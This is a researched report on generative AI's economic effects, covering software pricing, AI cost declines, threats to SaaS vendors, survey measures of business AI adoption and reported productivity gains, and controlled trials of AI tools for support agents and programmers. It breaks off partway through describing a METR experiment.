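| Product | New price from | Price per user per month | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace Business Standard | January 2025 | $12 to $14 | 17% |
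| Google Workspace Business Plus | January 2025 | $18 to $22 | 22% |
| Slack business plan | June 2025 | $12.50 to $15 | 20% |
| Salesforce Enterprise and Unlimited editions | August 2025 | Varies by product | 6% on average |
| Microsoft 365 E3 | July 2026 | $36 to $39 | 8% |
| Microsoft 365 E5 | July 2026 | $57 to $60 | 5% |
| Microsoft 365 F3 | July 2026 | $8 to $10 | 25% |

Google's price increase has the clearest link to AI. Google (2025) announced that its Workspace business plans would include Gemini, which customers had bought as an add-on. CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes* (2025) described the AI as free of charge, although nearly every customer's price per user went up. A firm that never wanted Gemini now pays $2 more per user on the Standard plan, while one that already bought the add-on may pay less than before.

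Microsoft's increase is harder to attribute. Microsoft (2025) announced it together with new AI, security and device management features, and a customer can't tell how much of the extra $3 pays for the AI. According to Foley, Microsoft also cited new features when it raised the price of E3 by 12.5% in March 2022, from $32 to $36, months before ChatGPT came out. The 2026 increase is smaller, at 8%, and came more than four years later. Consumer prices rose by about 10% between 2022 and 2025 alone, so E3 has become cheaper relative to other things.

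Vendors would have raised some prices without generative AI, so only the part of each increase beyond what they would have charged anyway counts as its effect. Salesforce justified its 6% price increase by citing "significant ongoing innovation and customer value", which could describe almost any software update.

Price rises of this size could account for a large part of spending growth, though not most of it. In July 2026 Gartner estimated that software spending grew 13.9% in 2025, up from the 11.9% it had forecast in October 2025. If every vendor had raised prices by 6% that year, the quantity sold would still have had to grow by 7.5% to produce that growth (1.139 ÷ 1.06 = 1.075). List prices probably contributed less than this, because many vendors did not raise them in 2025 and large customers negotiate discounts. Customers on existing contracts also pay the old price for a while. Microsoft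 applies its new prices at the first renewal after 1 July 2026, so some customers won't pay them until 2027 or later.

### Why AI bills rise while AI gets cheaper

The price of AI itself has fallen sharply over the same period. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the AI research group Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

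The decline is steepest, at 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

A firm's AI bill can still rise, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Suppose a retailer uses AI to answer 100,000 customer questions a month at one cent each, for a total of $1,000. A year later the price has fallen to a thirteenth, and the same answers cost $77. But AI that can handle a whole refund now costs $1 a case instead of $13, so the retailer starts using it for 2,000 refunds a month. Its monthly bill has more than doubled, to $2,077, although the price of each task has fallen by 92%.

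Agents have increased usage in much this way. They account for 80% of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, according to Menlo Ventures. Their usage there overtook human usage in early February 2026 and then grew 37-fold, while human usage grew fivefold. THE Journal describes the change as a move from buying access for employees to paying for work that agents do. An agent can keep using tokens after its user stops working, so its usage isn't limited by how many questions an employee can ask in a day.

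Firms also tend to move to better models rather than take the full saving from staying on old ones. According to Menlo's 2026 figures, reported by 岳, open models, which anyone can download and run, cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens. Closed models, available only through the developer or its partners, averaged $0.70. Yet open models handled only 19% of US enterprises' tokens and received 4% of their spending on models.

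Some buyers do save money by switching models. *AI Early Adopter Series* (Liu, 2026), which draws on interviews for the data company YipitData, describes one firm that cut its monthly bill from $60,000–70,000 to about $2,000 this way. If many firms did the same, AI spending could fall while usage kept growing.

### The sell-off and the estimate of lost SaaS growth

So far AI appears to have added to firms' software spending, but it could also reduce that spending by replacing products they already rent. *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* (2026), by Forrester, which sells research to technology buyers, reports that software companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value in seven days in early February 2026. Investors feared that AI agents would reduce the number of seats customers needed and that small teams could use AI to copy complex products.

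On 24 February Anthropic announced that its AI would connect to several established products, including Salesforce and Docusign, instead of bypassing them. SaaS shares rose that day but did not recover their earlier losses. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined about 30 companies around that date and found that only some of the heavily traded ones fell sharply in price. Investors apparently judged companies by their business models rather than selling everything AI might affect.

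An index of 153 enterprise software companies fell 23.8% by 10 April and then rose 25.0% from its low by 10 November, according to *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. This left the index about 5% below where it began.

钛媒体 concludes that companies' results disproved the fear of replacement. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, so neither their fall nor their recovery can show what customers spent in 2026.

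Menlo estimates that SaaS grew about 11%, and that it would have grown about 13% without AI. The gap nearly matches the $12.6 billion that moved to AI-native vendors. If Menlo derived the gap from that figure, the estimate depends on what 400 executives said about their budgets, and it leaves out software that firms decided not to buy because they already had an AI tool.

Company results up to autumn 2026 fit a slowdown better than a collapse. SaaStr notes that total software spending is growing faster than the median SaaS company, and that growth has slowed for products priced per seat, such as those for sales, marketing and collaboration. Using Tropic's purchasing data, Walters (2026) reports in *AI Spending and Pricing Trends H1 2026* that some established vendors in security, compliance and financial planning were growing faster than they had in years.

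Several AI-native vendors grew much faster from a smaller base. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, increased its annualized revenue from $200 million to more than $400 million between May and October 2026, according to 钛媒体. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, went from $492 million to $1 billion in four months.

Even so, growth in spending by AI-native vendors' existing customers has slowed a little. Walters tracks net dollar retention, which is what a group of customers pays now, after cancellations, as a percentage of what the same group paid a year earlier. For AI-native vendors it peaked at 136% in April 2026, fell for two months and levelled off in July.

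### The case that AI is replacing software

People who expect AI to displace software can point out that displacement may begin with firms buying less new software, which a count of cancellations would miss. Liu studied the 100 firms with the fastest-growing AI spending in YipitData's panel and found that they generally weren't cutting software, but were buying fewer new tools and seats and asking whether AI could do a job before signing a multiyear contract. One finance leader said AI let the company "maintain what we have without growing".

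Some firms have gone further by building their own software. One firm Liu interviewed had replaced Expensify, which handles expense claims, and Lattice, which handles performance reviews, with tools it built itself. The Information reported that C1, which sells software for heating and cooling systems, was using OpenAI's models to develop its own customer database, the kind of product Salesforce sells.

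AI makes building software in-house cheaper because coding agents can do work that once took a team of programmers months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) puts the share of in-house builders who are replacing paid vendors at 18.6%, and proposes repeating the survey by 2028 to see whether the share has risen. It warns that the national accounts may miss an early shift, because they value in-house software by developers' pay and do not track cancelled seats. If a firm replaced a $100,000 subscription with $10,000 of a programmer's time, both its software spending and the official figure for investment would understate how much software it was using.

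Newcomers are also winning customers in several kinds of software. Ramp (2026) found that the share of firms using AI-native product-analytics tools rose 17 percentage points in a year, while the share using incumbents' tools fell 4.5 points. Incumbents still received most of the money, although long contracts may be delaying their loss of revenue.

### The case that AI is expanding the market

The case for expansion begins with the customer databases, accounting systems and personnel records that a business runs on. Menlo found little evidence that enterprises were replacing these core systems with AI, according to SaaStr. The executives Liu interviewed gave practical reasons for keeping them. One called switching an accounting and planning system "brutal", and another worried about being unable to open a customer's support ticket. The executives represented only five firms, but those firms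 came from a group of unusually heavy AI buyers, where replacement should appear first.

Firms looking for money to spend on AI also seem more inclined to cut outside labour than software. In March 2026 the investment bank Jefferies asked chief information officers which spending they would most likely cut heavily to fund AI. According to 钛媒体, 71% named IT services and the companies that install systems, compared with 12% for back-office software and none for security software. Moving money from consulting to AI software increases total software spending.

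AI could even increase demand for older products. 钛媒体 cites an estimate that AI agents will let firms design and build a new planning system in two or three months instead of six to nine. Firms that put off an upgrade because of installation costs might then go ahead. The same article cites an a16z survey in which 88% of respondents said their use of customer databases had not fallen over the past year. Spending could still have fallen, though, because a firm can use its database more than ever while buying licences for fewer salespeople.

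Cheaper programming helps software vendors as well as firms that want to build their own software. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) points out that vendors can use the same AI, so they can respond with better products or lower prices. A vendor can also spread the cost of maintenance and security over thousands of customers, while a firm that writes its own system must pay for all of it.

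Both cases are partly right because they concern different parts of software spending. The evidence fits an overall market that is growing with AI, while products sold by the seat grow more slowly than they would have without it. There is little evidence that firms are abandoning core systems. The size of the slowdown is harder to determine because much of it would consist of purchases that never took place.

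### A study that could settle it

A better test would compare firms according to how much generative AI could help with their work, judged before ChatGPT came out. If AI raised software spending, spending should have grown faster after 2022 at the firms with more of that work. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = change in software spending at highly exposed firms − change at less exposed firms

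Comparing the two groups would remove the effects of interest rates and inflation if these affected both groups equally. A comparison of AI users with non-users would be less reliable, because firms choose whether to use AI.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) describes a suitable measure of exposure for a study of Canadian firms' productivity. Each occupation gets a score based on how many of its tasks a language model could help with. Tasks that a model can do directly count in full, and those that need additional software count half. The firm's exposure is then an average across its workforce:

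firm's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of payroll × occupation's score)

If 60% of a firm's payroll goes to staff with an exposure score of 0.5 and 40% to staff with a score of 0.1, the firm's exposure is 0.34. The payroll shares date from 2019–2021, so a firm cannot have changed them in response to ChatGPT. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) built a similar measure for US public companies and used it to study their market value. Researchers could use either measure with software spending as the outcome.

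They would also have to check that software spending was growing at similar rates in the two groups before 2022. Highly exposed firms include many banks and technology companies, which may have bought more software in the pandemic or reacted more strongly to interest rates. Suppose spending rose by 40% at exposed firms between 2022 and 2025 and by 30% at the others. If spending at the exposed firms had already been growing three percentage points a year faster, about nine of the ten points would reflect that earlier difference rather than AI. Comparing firms within the same industry would reduce this problem.

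Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, comes closest to this design. Using records from a large US expense-management platform, he followed firms' quarterly spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. He measured each firm's exposure as the share of its spending that went to online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork, before ChatGPT's release, then compared firms with high and low exposure afterward. But he was studying whether AI replaced freelancers, so he measured spending on freelancers and on AI providers. Applying the same method to all of a firm's software payments would be much more informative about whether AI displaced other software spending.

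*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures companies' exposure to AI from the behaviour of their share prices up to September 2025, and compares their capital spending over the next three reported quarters with the same quarters a year earlier. A company one standard deviation more exposed raised its capital spending by about 9.6% more, after adjusting for industry and other characteristics. There was no significant effect on research and development. Capital spending includes buildings and servers but leaves out most subscriptions and tokens, so the result could reflect data centres more than software. Investors may also have favoured companies that already planned to expand.

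Even a well-designed comparison of firms exposed and unexposed to AI would miss price increases that AI causes for both groups. When Google or Microsoft raises the price of its office suite, a roofing company and a law firm both pay more, and subtracting one group's change in spending from the other's removes the increase. Researchers would need to use contracts and renewal prices to estimate this effect separately.

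## Surveys of firms on AI use and the gains they report

About 25% of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau's latest survey, while 57% of Ramp's customers pay for it. The gains firms report are still small. In late 2025, 89% of executives surveyed in four countries said AI had not changed productivity at their firms. A separate group of US finance executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staff implied a gain of about 0.6%.

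### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses in six groups of 200,000. A different group receives the questions every two weeks, so each firm gets them every 12 weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, puts the number of responses at about 20,000 a round in late 2025, or one in ten of the firms surveyed. The firms that answered were similar in size to US businesses as a whole, but they may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

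From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". This wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so a builder who used ChatGPT only to write to customers could correctly answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions", to which the same builder would answer yes.

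The early figures below come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The later ones are Census figures compiled in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to healthcare organisations.

| Two weeks ending | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
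| 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The new wording immediately raised reported AI use by about seven percentage points, as much as it grew over the following eleven months. A chart that joined the old and new figures would therefore show a false surge in AI use at the end of 2025.

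The effect of the wording also differed between industries. According to Allen, the reported rate of AI use rose by 7.5 points in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, and by 10.6 points in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. Manufacturing's rate more than doubled, probably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not to make their products.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The question now uses that term and adds that it was formerly called AI. The first result with the new wording was 0.4 points lower than the one before. That is within the survey's usual variation, since the rate had dropped 1.4 points in early February with no change of wording.

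Small movements in this survey have misled people before. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart by the investment firm Apollo in which AI use at companies with at least 250 employees seemed to be falling, from around 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the rate for companies of that size rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, compared with 23.3% for firms with one to four employees.

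### Why Ramp's rate was four times higher

In April 2025 Ramp, which could see businesses' payments directly, reported that 35.5% of businesses were paying for AI, when the Census figure was 8%. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ramp's economist* (2025), Ramp argued that the Census figure was too low because the Bureau relied on one respondent per company and asked only about AI used in producing goods and services.

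The table adds later figures from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* and from Kharazian.

| Date | Ramp | Census | Ramp ÷ Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 35.5% | 8% | 4.4 |
| Late 2025, old Census question | 44.8% | about 10% | about 4.5 |
| Late 2025, new Census question | 44.8% | 17.3% | 2.6 |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25.0% | 2.3 |

Ramp was right that the wording mattered, since most of the fall in the ratio of its rate to the Census rate came when the Bureau changed its question. But Ramp's rate is still more than twice the Census rate, and the gap has widened from 27.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

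Much of the remaining gap arises because Ramp's customers are larger than most US firms and quicker to adopt technology. Size can't explain all of it, because the Census rate is only 41% even among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with Ramp's 57%. Differences between industries can't explain all of it either. Ramp found that 36% of its retail customers paid for AI in October 2025, while the Census rate for retailers was only about 14% in May 2026. Retailers that manage their spending with Ramp's software probably differ from other retailers in ways that also make them more likely to buy AI. The St. Louis Fed summarises Ramp's index as showing that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI, but the index covers only Ramp's customers.

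Ramp's rate should be lower than the Census rate because it counts only paid use, while the Census survey also counts firms that rely on free chatbots. But an invoice can show AI use that the person answering the Census survey doesn't know about. In late 2025, about 10–11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. Counting all of those businesses as users would raise the Census rate to about 29% at most.

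Paying for AI also doesn't prove that a firm uses it, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, which invests in AI companies.

### Counting firms or counting workers

Some surveys produce much higher rates by giving large employers more weight:

share of firms = firms using AI ÷ all firms

share of employment = employees of firms using AI ÷ all employees

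*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025 and that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. The share of employment is higher because firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, and they employ 56% of workers while making up 0.9% of firms.

The headline rates from Ramp and the Census Bureau both count firms, so weighting by employment does not explain the gap between them. It does help explain a much higher figure from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a monthly survey of executives, in which firms using AI accounted for 78% of employment in November 2025. Allen thinks the biggest reason for the 60-point gap between that figure and the Census Bureau's 18% is that the surveys sample and count different things. But weighting the Census answers by employment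 narrows the gap by only 14 points.

The other 46 points must have other causes. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use, which the Bureau designed the original wording to capture. Senior executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

None of these rates measures how much a firm uses AI. A company counts as a user whether one employee asks a chatbot a question every two weeks or a thousand employees depend on AI all day. Surveys of individual workers come closer to measuring this. In a national survey cited by Allen, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

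### What executives say AI has done

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest survey of results. The researchers worked with the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany and an Australian university to survey nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The organisers did not pay the American and British executives, and checked their positions by telephone before admitting them. This matters because impostors can make up a large share of the respondents in paid online surveys of executives.

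On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, most often to generate text. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected how many people their firm employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

These percentages include firms that did not use AI. If every firm that reported an effect on sales per employee was an AI user, about 16% of users reported one (11 ÷ 69), and the rest had noticed no change.

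The same executives expected more from the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, or a little under 0.5% a year. American executives predicted 2.25%. The average prediction combines a 0.8% rise in output with a 0.7% cut in employment, so about half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people.

A follow-up in summer 2026 covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, and 78% of their firms used AI. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the previous three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The 78% is not directly comparable with the earlier 69%, because Canada, Mexico and South Africa had joined the survey.

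The Census Bureau has found similarly little effect on jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of respondents said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change, according to Tabarrok. Two years earlier, 94.6% had reported no change. These figures are probably shares of AI users rather than of all firms, because 5.4% reported a change in the earlier round, when only about 5% of firms used AI.

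### Perceived gains and revenue

The finance executives in the CFO Survey reported larger gains. Their median firm planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyses 734 responses from late 2025. The executives estimated how much AI had changed eleven aspects of their firms, including output per worker, revenue and employment.

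This gave the researchers two ways to estimate the gain in productivity. They could take the answer about output per worker directly, or work it out from the answers about revenue and employment:

revenue-based gain ≈ revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Executives who were asked directly reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025, according to the Richmond Fed, while the revenue-based gain was about 0.6%. For 2026, the executives directly estimated a gain of 3.0%. Their forecasts of revenue and employment implied gains of 2.4% at firms with at least 500 employees and 1.6% at smaller ones.

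Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the perceived and revenue-based gains probably reflects a delay before better work brings in revenue, along with quality improvements that customers have not yet paid for. The executives may also have overestimated how much more their staff were producing. Surveying the same firms again would help to separate these explanations. If revenue is only delayed, the revenue-based gain should rise to the level the executives perceived in 2025.

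The revenue-based figure is a stricter measure, but it still isn't an independent check, because it depends on what executives said about AI's effect on revenue. A company's accounts don't show which sales AI caused.

Both averages are also approximate because the executives chose from ranges. The researchers counted "little to no change" as zero, a rise of 1–5% as 3%, and a rise of more than 10% as 15%. Suppose 60% of firms choose the 1–5% range and the rest report no change. The calculated average would be 1.8%, but if the firms in that range had each gained only 1%, the true average would be 0.6%. The researchers also left out anyone who answered "not sure", which raised the average if AI had done little at those firms.

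Revenue per worker can rise without workers producing more. Baslandze and colleagues attribute most of the revenue-based gain to total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. But they measure output by revenue, so a firm that used AI to set higher prices would seem more productive even if it sold the same amount.

Revenue is also not the same as profit. A firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million would bring in an extra $276,000 in revenue from a 0.6% gain. If it spent the median $35,000 on AI, it would break even if about 13 cents of each extra dollar remained after its other costs. This is only an illustration, because it combines an average gain for 2025 with a median budget for 2026.

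The productivity gains firms reported from AI were most strongly associated with better products and with reaching or serving customers more effectively. Cutting labour costs had no consistent association with these gains, although it mattered somewhat more at large firms.

Yotzov and colleagues collected their data at about the same time as Baslandze and colleagues, and both groups worked with the Atlanta Fed, yet their results seem to differ widely. Some of the difference comes from what they asked. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which is close to the revenue-based measure. An executive could truthfully say that AI had made employees more productive but had not yet changed sales.

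### The claim that 95% of AI projects fail

In August 2025, many news outlets reported a much bleaker figure, that 95% of companies' generative AI projects had produced no return. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA, a group that began at the MIT Media Lab and develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report recommends AI systems that remember and learn from their users, which is close to what the group works on.

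The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. About 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built or bought for a specific task, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had successfully put one into production. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

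The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that had never evaluated such a tool and another 40% that had looked at one but not run a pilot, so neither group had a project that could fail. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded (5 ÷ 20), which is still a low rate but five times the one in the headlines.

The figure also leaves out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which about 40% of organisations had deployed. The report concluded that these mainly helped individuals work faster and did little to raise profit, but it did not use company accounts to measure either effect.

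The sample is too small for a precise estimate. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents about three organisations. If it came from the survey, it represents about eight respondents. Even if the survey had used a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%, and it instead drew on people attending industry conferences.

Even a perfect survey of this kind could not show that AI had produced no return, because many firms had not measured it. A firm that saved $50,000 without recording it would look the same in the results as one that saved nothing. The research also ended in mid-2025, before firms made much use of the agents that now account for most of the tokens they use.

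### Scaling and profit in 2026

The share of successful firms is higher in more recent surveys, but they define success differently. In an early 2026 survey, Gartner found that 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or had adopted an "AI-first" approach.

Scaling is a poor measure of value. A bank might count as having scaled AI if it gave every department an assistant nobody needed, but not if it used AI only to detect fraud, even if that saved millions.

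Gross (2026) reports in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* that nearly three-quarters of senior executives had successfully scaled fewer than a quarter of their AI pilots. Two-thirds said their organisation struggled to measure the return on AI. Many firms in these surveys may therefore not know whether AI is paying off, although 85% of the leaders in Gartner's survey planned to spend more on it in 2026.

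McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, according to Benaich. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. So more than half of the organisations that used AI had either seen no increase in earnings from it or could not identify one.

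| Source | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The GenAI Divide*, first half of 2025 | A task-specific tool in production with a marked, lasting effect | 5% of organisations |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Any effect on sales per employee over three years | 11% of firms |
| Gartner, early 2026 | AI scaled across several units, or an AI-first approach | 22% of organisations |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Some positive effect on earnings | 37% of respondents |

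These figures do not show that success rose from 5% to 37% in a year. McKinsey's respondents tended to work for large organisations, and 36% were at companies with revenue above $1 billion. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues came from a much wider range of firms. McKinsey's 37% also includes any positive effect on profits, however small, so a company that earned an extra $10,000 counts the same as one that earned an extra $10 million.

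### Why reported gains can be wrong

Executives generally know their firm's sales and how many people it employs. Yotzov and colleagues found that the British executives' answers on both closely matched published company accounts, but no accounts show what sales would have been without AI.

A firm's sales per employee might rise by 6% in the year it introduces AI. If sales per employee rose by 5% at similar firms without AI, AI probably added no more than about one percentage point, but an executive who doesn't know those firms' figures may credit AI with much more. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, so comparing users with non-users would introduce selection bias.

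Estimates of time saved are often guesses too. Few firms time a task before introducing AI, so employees have to remember how long it used to take. In one experiment, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Executives can mistake even an accurate estimate of time saved for extra output. Suppose AI lets employees finish a week's work in 36 hours instead of 40. If they spend half of the four saved hours on more of the same work, output rises by about 5.6%. It rises by 11% only if they spend all four hours this way, and not at all if the next stage of the process can't handle more. An executive who hears that staff save four hours a week may still report an 11% gain in output per worker.

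The person answering may also have chosen or approved the AI tools, which makes it awkward to report that the tools achieved nothing. Allen suggests that managers and employees may have been reluctant to admit using AI soon after ChatGPT's release, when companies were worried about security, but that senior leaders may now want to present AI as evidence that they are making the firm more efficient. If so, reported gains could rise from one year to the next even if actual gains stayed the same.

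This bias makes the small gains in the executive surveys more convincing. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity by the end of 2025, even though they may be inclined to exaggerate what AI has done.

Executives can also miss real gains. They used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average in that survey, so many have little direct experience of what it does for their staff. An employee who finishes early may not tell anyone. The answers can also omit small gains, since an executive whose firm became 0.5% more productive would reasonably choose "little to no change", even though a gain of that size across a whole economy would be worth a great deal.

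Forecasts of gains deserve more caution than reports of past ones, although firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a BEA working paper that compared firms' expectations in the Census survey with what happened six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by only 14%. By the end of 2025, the forecast was nearly exact, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it six months later. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries, which depend partly on how much customers will pay.

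## Controlled experiments on workers using AI

With early generative AI tools, customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, and programmers at three companies completed about 26% more tasks. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Newer AI agents have since surpassed all of those tools, and few randomised trials cover them. Gains on single tasks also tend to be larger than the gains to the firm as a whole. For example, programmers with AI write far more code but finish only a little more software.

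### What random assignment adds

A randomised trial removes selection bias by assigning the tool at random, so a large enough difference between the groups' later work can be attributed to the tool. The more people's work varies, the larger that difference must be. Researchers measure the uncertainty in the estimated effect with a standard error. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and if it includes zero, the tool may have had no effect.

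Many employees ignore a tool that their employer offers, so researchers often report the effect of the offer and the effect on users separately:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share of people who use the tool because of the offer

If offering an assistant raises average output by 5%, and half the staff use it because of the offer, those users gain 10% on average. A firm that buys a seat for everyone should expect an average gain of 5% per seat, because it also pays for the seats that nobody uses.

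A trial takes months to run and sometimes years to publish, while AI tools change every few months. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a complex programming task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. They warned against assuming that a result from the summer of 2024 would hold for other or later tools.

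### Gains with early tools

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. It compared agents who had the assistant with those who did not have it yet. The rollout order was not random, so the result could be wrong if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

*Generative AI at work* (2025) found that agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. According to a summary of the study, the assistant was based on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

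*Generative AI in Action* (2026) notes that the assistant in the study may have helped newer agents most because it passed on the habits of the best ones. The paper also reports its own field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers. A support centre with many new staff may therefore gain more than one with experienced staff.

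Programmers' work is easier to count than most office work, because companies track it in software. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, in which randomly chosen developers got access to GitHub Copilot before the others. The version they used, from 2022 and 2023, suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. The researchers counted pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to review.

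| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in users' weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | +27% | +2% to +53% |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% |
| Combined | 4,867 in the analysis | | +26% | +6% to +46% |

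The intervals are wide because developers completed no pull requests in most weeks. The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise trials, so about 64% of the weight falls on Microsoft. Microsoft employs two of the six researchers and owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with assumptions about who used Copilot, lowers the combined gain to 21%.

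The effect on quality differed between companies. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the code that Copilot users submitted. At Accenture, the success rate for compiling code fell by 17% among Copilot users.

Less experienced developers gained more in Cui and colleagues' study too, but this may not be a general rule. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined code that 160,097 developers published online and found that senior developers seemed to benefit. It estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The study was observational, so selection may have distorted both findings.

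*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these trials to cover office work more broadly, gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and followed the workers for six months. Copilot, then in its first year on sale, could summarise meetings and draft emails. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, whose software recorded how the workers spent their time.

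Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence cut that by 1.3 hours (interval 0.9 to 1.7). People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week (2.7 to 4.4). Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that the licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users.

Workers with Copilot replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they were doing the same email work in less time. But they spent no less time in meetings and completed few, if any, more documents. They also gained 1.4 hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, defined as blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. Cutting email raises this measure even if nobody gets more done.

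Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can decide by themselves how to handle email but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The average also doesn't show differences between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose.

Results from different trials are hard to combine because the trials measure different things, such as issues per hour, pull requests and hours spent on email. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, of which a typical study used only five.

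### Felt speed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

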